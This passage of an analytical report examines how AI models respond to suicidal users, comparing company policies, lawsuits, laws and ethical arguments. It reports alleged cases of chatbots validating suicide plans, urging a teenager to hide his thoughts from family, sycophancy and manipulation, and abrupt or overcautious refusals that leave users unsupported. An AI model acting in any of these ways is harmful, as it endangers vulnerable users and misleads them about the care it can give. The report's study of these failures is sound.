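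OpenAI has revised the document several times since. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October it announced a reorganisation around underlying values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic relies more on judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution, published in January 2026, still contains a few firm instructions for a crisis. Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business customer has told it. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having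 other support. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk.

That last condition is in tension with Nepal's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped its recommendation after one refusal, since every user in the test had disclosed suicidal thoughts. Anthropic doesn't specify how often Claude should repeat a suggestion, so this isn't clearly a breach. In its December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic comes closer to a combined policy, asking Claude to respond with compassion and point people towards helplines, professionals, friends or family.

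The table compares these texts with Google's policy for Gemini, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarised in February 2026.

| Instructions | What the assistant must do | Further support it may give | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general (October 2025) | Acknowledge feelings and stay in the conversation, unless a business or user overrides this | Explore what the person is going through | No diagnosis or specific treatment; no undermining of human ties |
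| OpenAI, ages 13 to 17 (December 2025) | Encourage the teenager to involve a trusted adult when risk is credible | Information and safer alternatives | No help with hiding harm |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Point to emergency help when a life is at risk | Emotional support, alongside other sources | No dropping of professional help on request if there are signs of risk |
| Google's policy for Gemini (February 2026) | Redirect to crisis resources when the risk seems high | None described | The conversation doesn't continue |

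None of these instructions specifically requires the assistant to ask about reasons for living or write a safety plan. OpenAI and Anthropic allow both, so whether a user gets them depends on training and on how the conversation goes.

In June 2026, Partnership on AI published a survey that sorts companies' responses to suicidal users into six types of intervention, ranging from hotline referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding. The survey draws partly on what company representatives said at a workshop in March, so it includes information that outsiders lack but is also partly the companies' own account. It lists an unsolved problem that also affects the community helper model: how AI assistants should use clinical guidance written for conversations between humans.

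### Where a combined reply can go wrong

The conversation about the sister went well partly because the person told the truth. Somebody who fears the police might write "not tonight" and mean the opposite. Even honest answers predict little, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that some specialists doubt that anyone should sort people into risk levels. An assistant still has to decide how urgently to respond, but it can avoid much of the harm from a wrong guess by asking again and by giving the crisis number even to people who seem in little danger.

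A second weakness is that nobody may follow up. Safety plans have the best results where someone stays in touch, but an assistant usually waits for the user to come back. ChatGPT now keeps short safety summaries, which carry signs of danger from earlier conversations into later ones, but OpenAI says they aren't meant to be general long-term memory. The assistant might therefore know next week that the user had been suicidal without knowing that they had planned to text their sister. The simplest remedy is to give a copy of the plan to someone who can ask about it later, such as the sister.

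Support can also drift into therapy. An exchange that begins with a text message can become, over twenty nights, a long examination of the person's childhood with no clinician involved. If each conversation leads only to another conversation with the assistant, the assistant has stopped acting as a community helper. Checking for this is more useful than banning therapeutic techniques. A ban wouldn't draw a clear line, because grounding exercises come from therapy and are probably harmless in most chats.

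The last problem arises when the assistant has been playing a character. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months as a zany alien friend. If the alien switches to speaking like a crisis worker, the user may feel that their friend has vanished when they most need that friend. But if it asks about suicide in character, it may seem to be joking. Kaveladze and colleagues leave the solution to designers working with users, people who have lived through crises, and clinicians. One option is for the assistant to drop the character openly while staying warm: "I'm going to stop being the alien for a bit, because what you just said sounds real. I'm an AI, and I want to ask you about it properly."

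## How liability and law shape the response

A company deciding whether its assistant should ask about a suicidal user's sister, or only give a crisis line number, also has to consider who might sue. American law has traditionally been harder on people who help badly than on people who don't help at all. That could push a company towards only giving the number, even if it expected that doing both would save more lives.

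### Helping badly and not helping

In most US states, a passer-by who sees a stranger collapse has no legal duty to call an ambulance. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, such as jailer and prisoner, and for people who caused the danger.

Another exception covers someone who starts to help. They must take reasonable care, and they may be liable if their carelessness increases the danger or if the person they are helping is harmed by relying on them. Suppose an assistant told the person with the sister, "I'll check on you in the morning," and the person then decided not to text her. If no message came and the person was hurt, the family could argue that the person had relied on the promise instead of getting real help. The assistant's maker would have a better defence if the assistant had admitted it couldn't check on anyone. It is unsettled whether a conversation with a chatbot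 counts as starting to help.

To win a negligence case, a family must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. Causation is difficult to prove after a suicide. Courts long treated the death as the person's own independent act, so they didn't count anyone else's earlier conduct as its legal cause, though they now recognise more exceptions.

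Under California's strict product liability law, a family must show that the product was defective but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, a company can argue that talking with the assistant helps many other users, but it would struggle to prove this because nobody has run the kind of clinical trial needed. Companies also dispute that a chatbot is a product.

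Unlike a stranger, a licensed clinician must assess a patient's suicide risk competently and take reasonable steps to keep the patient safe, and can lose their licence for failing to do so. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to extend such duties to unlicensed counsellors. The parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, partly because it feared that liability would deter people from seeking help.

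That ruling may be the closest precedent for an assistant that acts as a community helper. But the pastors counselled people they knew and didn't sell a product to hundreds of millions of strangers, so a company can't count on the same treatment.

### Why a company might prefer to do less

In an example with invented figures, 100 people in a group of suicidal users would die under a route-only policy. A combined policy prevents 20 of those deaths, but its occasional bad replies contribute to five others, so 15 fewer people die overall. The company pays $10 million whenever a court holds it responsible for a death, which happens in 40% of the deaths to which a bad reply contributed and 1% of the others.

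| | Route-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths to which a bad reply contributed | 0 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 100 | 80 |
| Expected payments over bad replies | $0 | $20 million |
| Expected payments over other deaths | $10 million | $8 million |
| **Total expected payments** | **$10 million** | **$28 million** |

The policy that saves 15 lives would cost the company $18 million more. The 20 people the policy helped barely affect the company's accounts, because nobody sues when a death is prevented.

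The result depends heavily on the 1% rate. If courts held the company responsible for 10% of the deaths in which its assistant had merely failed to help, both policies would cost $100 million, and above 10% the combined policy would be cheaper. Better replies would also lower the combined policy's cost, but at the 1% rate they would have to cut the five deaths to an average of 0.5 to match the other policy's cost.

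### Suits over what an assistant didn't do

A chatbot's failure to help a suicidal user is easier to trace than a passer-by's, because the company may have a log of what the user disclosed, whether its systems flagged it, and what the assistant wrote back.

Families have begun to sue over such failures. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, June 2026) reported a parent's claim that ChatGPT had not done enough to prevent their child's suicide. Michigan Public (2026) described seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI was negligent because it didn't report the shooter to the authorities after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning".

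OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that it couldn't have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling in that case might not settle what duties OpenAI has toward suicidal users, because courts have separate rules on warning people about violence by others.

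These suits show that families will bring claims over a missing reply, but not that they will win. A claim that a judge dismisses early costs a company little, so the 1% in the example could still be about right. But a route-only policy is riskier for a company than it looks, because its own log might show a user asking for help ten times and getting the same phone number each time.

State governments are suing OpenAI on grounds that largely avoid the question of rescue. In October 2026, eight attorneys general sued the company on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another suit under consumer protection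 law.

A company with no duty to rescue anyone can still break the law by misleading customers about safety. The states' examples of harm include failing to discourage suicide, so only referring a user to a human might not protect a company that had advertised its assistant as safe. But the states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. A company that read only that part of the complaints might conclude that its assistant should be colder.

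### The instructions in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, validated his plans, offered to draft a suicide note, and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. In the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, they also accused OpenAI of deliberately removing a protection for users in crisis.

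The lawyers base this on three versions of OpenAI's instructions:

| Date | What OpenAI's text told the assistant | How the family's lawyers interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | The assistant had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and don't change or quit the conversation | OpenAI dropped the refusal and put engagement first |
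| February 2025 | Don't encourage or enable self-harm, try to prevent imminent harm, and never change or quit the conversation | OpenAI weakened the protection again by taking self-harm off its list of disallowed content |

The 2022 text doesn't clearly support the lawyers' interpretation. It covers what to do when a user "requests inappropriate content". That would include a request for a story that glorifies self-harm, but not obviously a message from someone who says they want to die. Practice may also have changed less sharply than the table suggests, since Torous was still describing "go somewhere else" as the usual chatbot reply around early 2025.

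The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's motive for keeping the conversation going. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team had told The New York Times before the suit that ChatGPT was supposed to keep talking while directing people to helplines because users found it jarring when the conversation was cut off. Both explanations could be true, since people may also be more likely to keep using a chatbot whose replies feel less like a rejection.

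Edelson PC argues that OpenAI gave its model an impossible task by telling it to stay in the conversation without enabling self-harm. This is one of the weaker arguments in the complaint, because crisis counsellors do this routinely. The lawyers have a stronger argument that the model couldn't do it reliably. They cite OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a success rate on self-harm instructions of 100% when tested with single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations.

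OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI said Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the company, he had also described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted.

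The referrals matter, but they don't address the family's main allegations. An assistant can give a helpline number and harmful material in the same reply. Axios' *Study*, an account of Transluce's evaluation, reports that this combination is becoming more common, though mainly because older models often gave the harmful material with no warning. Someone who has ignored dozens of referrals, or has tried to tell people and felt unheard, needs help with whatever is going wrong more than another referral.

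Relying on OpenAI's own records, the lawyers allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company failed to end the conversations or alert his parents.

### Whether the suits attack engagement itself

One early exchange in the complaint looks like good practice. When Adam told ChatGPT in late 2024 that life seemed meaningless, it asked open questions about what still mattered to him, and he replied, "I only take action and live for my family". A crisis counsellor would have recognised this as a reason for living and might then have asked about his brother or parents.

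The lawyers say that ChatGPT later undermined those ties. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly told him that his brother had met only the version of Adam that he let people see. If so, the assistant drew out a protective factor and then weakened it. Defenders of active engagement would condemn this, and the information it allegedly gave about methods, as strongly as the family does.

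But Edelson PC also objects to the open questions themselves, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT had become Adam's therapist. It accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence through "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy". A conversation that drew someone out about their sister's dog would use both. The lawyers also cite a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended a reply that would do little more than refer the person to a human, beginning, "I am not a human and cannot provide the support you need."

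The family makes two versions of the same demand, one broader than the other. In the final list, they ask the court to make ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when someone discusses *methods* of suicide or self-harm. In an earlier passage, they ask for the same when there is any "self-harm content". The person in the example could go on talking about their sister under the narrower demand, but the assistant might have to stop at their first message under the broader one.

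Plaintiffs' lawyers usually include every claim that might succeed, so the broad demands don't show what the family would accept or what a court would order. The most serious allegations concern assistants engaging badly with suicidal users, but some of the proposed remedies would also prevent good engagement.

Fortune (2025) reported seven other suits, filed in November 2025, with a similar mix of claims, including wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". That allegation concerns one model's behaviour rather than all supportive conversation.

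A suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib bears more directly on reasons for living. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), his father says that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If he is right, a long discussion of what makes life worth living deepened his son's despair.

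### What courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in a case about the companion app Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an intense relationship with a chatbot, and said that it had never shown him a message directing him to a crisis line.

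In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. She accepted that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

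The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an April 2026 procedural ruling in a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The judge refused to dismiss the case merely because of a parallel suit in state court, and did not decide who was responsible.

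A California court has grouped many of the other suits into a single proceeding so one judge can handle the questions they share. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number at 33. KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Until they do, a company's lawyers have to plan for a wide range of outcomes, including the bad ones that cautious lawyers tend to prepare for.

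### What the statutes require

Lawmakers have set rules faster than the courts have, but most of those rules concern referral and include little about what else an assistant may do.

| Law | Whom it covers | Does it require a referral? | Does it forbid active engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law (in force November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | Yes | No |
| California's SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Yes | Not expressly, but the wording is unclear |
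| California's AB 489 (in force January 2026) | Anyone who develops or deploys AI | No | No, but the AI can't pass as a licensed clinician |
| Illinois's AI therapy law (August 2025) | Anyone offering therapy in the state | No | It forbids therapy by AI, which it defines broadly |

It is unclear whether the two companion laws apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", as quoted by Built In. General-purpose assistants can do both. But an analysis written for the California Legislature during debate on the bill contrasts companion chatbots with "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the final law may cover some chatbots not designed purely for social use. The law also lets individuals sue, so a company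 that wrongly assumes its chatbot is exempt could end up in court.

The California wording is also ambiguous about what an assistant may say. An early draft, as the California Assembly summarised it, called for a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed. The final text, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, instead requires safeguards against "the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", which must include a referral when the user expresses such thoughts. The sensible reading is that the chatbot must not produce material that encourages suicide, but a nervous company could decide that "suicide content" includes the question "do you also think about ending your life?"

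The reporting rules add to the confusion. From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains. They must also describe any protocols that, according to the legislative analysis, "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, that phrase makes silence on the subject count as a safeguard. The referral count is also a poor measure of help, because it only records how often a crisis line's number appeared on a screen, and most people who see one don't call.

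New York's simpler law requires an operator to have a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts and refers the user to a crisis service, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It doesn't require the conversation to end. But its definition of a companion depends on features such as remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. An assistant that asked the next evening whether the sister had replied would fit that definition more closely, so a company that wants to avoid being covered by the law has a reason not to have its assistant follow up.

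Illinois goes furthest towards forbidding active engagement. Its 2025 law allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, and they can't let AI communicate with clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. That could cover almost any supportive reply to a suicidal person, since such a reply aims to improve their mental health, if only briefly. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, but peer support must come from people who have been through something similar. The maker of a general-purpose assistant that never presents itself as therapy probably has a good defence, but can't be certain.

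AB 489 is narrower. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it bars developers and deployers from stating or implying that a licensed health professional is behind an AI's output. An assistant can still help someone write a safety plan, as long as it doesn't pose as a clinician. Another California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

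### The FDA and the Chinese draft rules

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends mainly on what the maker intends it to do, which the agency judges largely from the maker's claims. The FDA regulates an app sold as a treatment for depression, but usually not a general-purpose assistant marketed without medical claims. When an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any.

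If a company tested whether its assistant reduced suicide attempts and advertised a good result, the FDA might regulate the assistant as a medical device. The company would be less likely to attract the FDA's attention if it offered the same conversations but tested nothing and claimed nothing. The FDA has good reason to check medical claims, but a company could respond by not running a trial whose results everyone else needs.

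In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. When a user explicitly raises suicide or self-harm, the draft requires a human to take over the conversation and the provider to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

No US law in the table requires this kind of warm handoff. Such a handoff would spare the person from having to decide whether to call someone, but it needs enough trained staff to answer whenever someone discloses suicidal thoughts. It would also take away privacy from people who use a chatbot because they fear what will happen if others find out. Some of them might learn to avoid the words that trigger the handoff, and the draft doesn't help a person who only hints.

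### Protecting developers who follow guidelines

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it follows agreed standards. Kaveladze and colleagues want one for developers who follow guidelines like theirs, so that fear of liability doesn't lead them to build assistants that only refer people elsewhere. Good Samaritan laws are a loose precedent. They protect people who give emergency help from claims of ordinary carelessness, but they generally don't excuse gross negligence and mostly protect volunteers.

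A 2025 Utah law gives the maker of a mental health chatbot a defence in certain cases about professional licensing if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. Licensed therapists must take part in developing the chatbot, and the maker must test it, plan for users at risk and put their safety ahead of engagement. The law covers chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy, so it does little for general-purpose assistants.

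In the invented example above, a safe harbour that cut the chance of paying over a bad reply from 40% to below 4% would make the combined policy the cheaper one. The company would then have no financial reason to choose the policy that saves fewer lives. But the same protection would also make the company less careful about what the assistant tells people. If the chance fell to 2%, preventing all five deaths from bad replies would save the company only $1 million in expected payments, compared with $20 million without the safe harbour.

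Who writes the guidelines also matters, because companies have both the most expertise and the most to gain from lenient rules. Even independent experts would have to write standards without knowing which replies prevent attempts. A company could then follow the guidelines exactly, still harm a user, and owe the family nothing. Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents and chat logs, and families would be less able to obtain them if judges dismissed their cases early.

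Another way to change the incentive is to make companies pay more often for failing to help. In the example, that worked once companies had to pay for 10% of those failures. But a company that has to pay for every warning sign it notices and ignores might stop looking for warning signs.

A narrow safe harbour seems worth trying despite these objections. It could protect a company against claims that its assistant shouldn't have asked about suicide, discussed a reason for living or helped with a safety plan. It would not protect a company whose assistant supplied suicide methods, agreed that a user should die or discouraged them from telling anyone. To qualify, a company would have to let outsiders check samples of real conversations, because a written policy shows only what the company intended. It would also have to publish later outcomes for users who agreed to follow-up. The protection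 could expire after a few years unless those results supported renewing it.

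## The moral arguments over the limits of an assistant's role

A safe harbour could settle whether a family may sue over a supportive conversation, but not whether the assistant should have had it. Crisis counsellors often regard inviting someone to keep talking as a basic part of their work. *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* (2025), from Sentio, a therapy training programme in California, calls it an open question whether AI should do the same. Continuing might help someone feel supported until they reach a person, but stopping and insisting on human help might be more responsible because the assistant can't keep anyone safe.

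### What an assistant can't do

Clinicians who want narrow limits often argue that nobody should take charge of a life-threatening situation without the skill to judge it and the means to act if it gets worse. An assistant can't see the person's face, check what they say or go to their door, so these clinicians think it should hand the person to somebody who can.

In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviews Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside wants chatbots to connect users with other people, not act as therapists. As a user's distress rises, she wants them to push harder for human contact and repeat each time that they are machines. She would also have them teach short calming exercises, such as paced breathing, and share stories from people who have survived suicidal thoughts. In an acute crisis, the chatbot would connect the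 person with 988 and suggest ways to lower their stress during the call. This clinical case for narrow limits therefore allows much of what a combined policy does, probably including a text to the sister, though it would rule out months of quasi-therapy.

How much competence an assistant needs depends on the task. Deciding that someone is safe to leave alone takes skill, but friends without any training ask each other about people they care about, such as a sister. The objection that an assistant can't send help is harder to answer. That limit is a good reason to involve a human early, but not to stop talking to the person while they decide whether to call.

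### Who answers for the care

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept an enforceable duty of care and AI models don't. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a "responsibility gap" in AI counselling. The user confides in what feels like a single counsellor, while engineers, designers, platform operators, regulators and the user each hold a small share of the responsibility. An assistant therefore can't provide care if care requires someone who is accountable for it.

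*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) denies that there is a responsibility gap. Current AI systems aren't moral agents, so they can't take responsibility away from people, and the designer is responsible for the design and how it performs. When a system does something nobody could have foreseen, we can ask whether anyone failed in their obligations, as we would after an unexpected allergic reaction to a drug, and sometimes we will find that nobody did.

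That seems right about blame, but a clinician's accountability also matters to the patient during treatment. A professional interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) described clients who felt she had broken their trust when she acted in response to their suicidal intent. They could be angry with her in person, and she could try to repair the relationship. A user who feels betrayed by an assistant has nobody to confront except a company's support desk.

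*Why care resists coding* aims this kind of objection mainly at AI that replaces human care, and accepts that AI may assist clinicians who remain accountable. The same distinction is useful outside a clinic, where an assistant can take over part of the caring by becoming someone's nightly confidant, or leave most of it to their sister by helping them text her. The company is still responsible if its assistant does less, because it also chose the policy of giving a user only a phone number.

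### Mistaking the assistant for a therapist

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, borrow the term "therapeutic misconception" from research ethics, where it describes patients in a trial who think the trial is meant to treat them, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. Users of a mental health chatbot can make a similar mistake by overestimating the care it can give. An assistant that asks a therapist's questions makes this mistake more likely, and people can't give informed consent to a service they have misunderstood.

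The paper's invented patient, Jane, loses her job and can no longer afford weekly therapy. Her therapist sees her less often and adds a $10-a-month chatbot that tracks her moods. Jane feels better and tells the chatbot things she never told the therapist. Some months later she tells it about suicidal thoughts, and it offers exercises, reading and hotline numbers. She is disappointed that it can't do more, but it has also alerted her therapist, who calls her. Someone who confides in a general-purpose assistant usually has no therapist for it to alert, so overestimating what it can do, as Jane did, could do them more harm.

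The assistant can say that it isn't a therapist, but that may not be enough. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite a study in which users of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, felt it was "a real person that showed concern", although it had reminded them that it wasn't a person.

Still, many users may want something other than a therapist. In a survey reported in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, only 34% of 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support said they wanted it to act like a therapist. Users who had seen more therapist-like behaviour and more promises of confidentiality reported relying on AI more, though the survey can't show which came first. An assistant should avoid promising confidentiality in any case, because its maker isn't bound by a clinician's rules.

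### Whether the concern is hollow

Another objection would apply even if users fully understood what they were talking to. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They cite evidence that patients disclose more, follow advice better and cope better with bad news when they sense that a clinician shares their worry. An AI may identify an emotion correctly, but it doesn't worry. It therefore either can't help patients in this way or does so by deceiving them into believing that somebody cares. They also fear that underfunded health systems will settle for imitated empathy, until people stop expecting real empathy when they suffer.

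Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, raises a related objection. As Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, a person who listens gives up limited time and emotional energy, which shows the other person that they matter. A chatbot gives up nothing and would respond just as warmly to anyone. Rubin and colleagues apply this argument to crisis helplines, whose callers mainly want someone to talk to.

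*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, asks whether AI's words leave people feeling understood, provided they know the words come from AI. It sets aside whether AI can feel empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring AI to have real feelings sets a stricter standard than that definition does.

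Montemayor and colleagues allow that a competent adult who knows it is AI might use it as a "smart journal", and that this could strengthen the person's autonomy, though they would not call it empathy. This concession covers a good deal of active engagement. A journal could include the question "What goes through your mind when you see her name?", but it would be dishonest for one to include "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", which Claude Opus 5 wrote in Nepal's test. The objection is a much stronger reason to change how an assistant talks about itself than to stop it asking about the user's life.

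The defect Perry sees in AI, that listening demands nothing of it, is also part of its appeal to people who feel like a burden. In the survey, 62.4% had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry anyone. AI let them talk without doing so, even if it left their belief about being a burden untested.

### One error in millions of conversations

A fault in a model can affect users everywhere on the same day, whereas a bad counsellor harms some of their own callers. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, a fault that affects one in a thousand of them would reach 1,200 people a week.

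Companies can also change how millions of conversations go without any user noticing. Nepal and colleagues compared consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. In OpenAI's two pairs, the average number of times a user had to refuse before the chatbot stopped fell by about half.

Kaveladze and colleagues reply that avoidance also has effects at scale, because a single decision to give only a phone number withholds support from every user. They think this could damage the mental health of a whole population. Corrections to an assistant also spread quickly, whereas retraining a profession takes years.

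Scale alone is therefore not a reason to prefer either policy, but it is a reason to introduce changes gradually and monitor the results. The failures of a handoff are still easier to predict, because a company can list most of the ways that giving out a phone number might fail, but not everything a model might say in an hour of conversation.

### Helping when it costs little

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything comparably important, we ought to do it. His example was wading into a pond to save a drowning child, even though it would muddy our clothes. One more reply costs an AI company very little and might help somebody stay alive.

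Defenders of a route-only policy can answer that Singer's rescuer is unlikely to make things worse. Most people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and an assistant that engages takes a greater risk of causing harm. One professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* cited "do no harm" and concluded that "the best thing is just to defer in that moment".

This answer weakens once the assistant is involved. The philosopher Joe Horton (2017) imagines that a collapsing building is about to crush two children. A passer-by could save one or both, but would lose their arms either way. Horton thinks the passer-by may decline to help, but that it would be wrong to save only one child. A company whose assistant already answers suicidal users has accepted some of the risk of helping. It needs a reason to withhold further help that adds almost no risk, such as asking what makes it hard to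 call.

The company may also have helped create the user's expectations. *Beyond the Single Turn* argues that a refusal feels like a broken relationship partly because of earlier design choices, including the assistant's warm tone. A company that encourages somebody to confide for weeks, then withdraws when they mention suicide, isn't much like a passer-by. Saltz and Leibowicz say that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may itself be harmful.

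Developers can easily overlook harm of this kind. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that evaluators who look only for harmful output will miss failures to give support that the user needed. In its own evaluation, about 31% of sessions after a crisis event or a callback included none of the behaviours that clinicians recommend.

### Being turned away

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm that can result when a safety system suddenly ends an emotional conversation. The person may feel rejected or ashamed and be less willing to look for help again. The paper has no new data and draws on counselling ethics, which treats dropping a client without any transition as abandonment.

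*Beyond the Single Turn* reports interviews with six users and ten mental health professionals, some of whom described how being referred elsewhere can feel. One user felt "infantilized" when his chatbot told him to see a doctor, since he obviously knew that doctors existed. A professional said that a bare crisis number might feel to users as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought a depressed person would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

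Yet the professionals generally favoured referral, because an unpredictable reply in a crisis seemed worse. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right, adding that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. So feeling rejected doesn't prove that the referral was a mistake, though the rejection matters more when the person has nowhere else to go.

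A company can avoid some of the hurt without allowing long conversations. Ni and Yang would have the assistant explain that the limit comes from its design, not from anything the user did, and then offer a choice, such as drafting a message to someone the user trusts or planning a call to a helpline.

### People who will talk to nobody else

In the survey, 16.3% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of those reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. That is only about 23 people, but for someone who will confide in an assistant or in no one, it hardly matters that a therapist would do better.

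Some people avoid human help for practical reasons. One participant feared that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. A crisis line number doesn't solve that problem, but it might come up in a conversation with an assistant, and the person could then ask a counsellor or a neighbour about it. Many of the users in *It happened to be the perfect thing* had turned to chatbots because therapy was too expensive, unavailable or hadn't helped. One said that using a chatbot had made him more comfortable speaking to a therapist.

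*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of 18 Americans who used general-purpose models for emotional support, calls their position a "structurally unfair tradeoff". They accept the risks because they lack other support, and companies have optimised the available systems to deepen engagement. Choosing AI because nothing else is available is a weak endorsement of it, but taking the assistant away would leave these people with even less support. The unfairness is a better argument for demanding more from companies than for taking the assistant away. Whiteside wants companies to help fund crisis services so that 988 has enough staff to take direct handoffs.

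### Trying to change someone's mind about living

An assistant that discusses reasons for living tries to influence what users believe about their own lives, as well as to comfort them. A critic may reasonably say that a company should not shape such a personal belief, especially in private conversations with millions of people of every religion and none.

The critic has a good case against an assistant supplying values. An assistant that tells everyone "your family needs you" will sometimes say it to a person whose family abused them. Drawing out the user's own reasons, such as a dog or Sunday walks, avoids most of this problem. It may also work better. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* cites evidence that advice may make people disengage and that questions drawing on what they already know are more effective.

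Drawing out a person's own reasons for living still steers them. The assistant asks what stopped them last night, but doesn't ask for their best argument for dying. After twenty such questions, the person may be less aware of being steered than if the assistant had lectured them.

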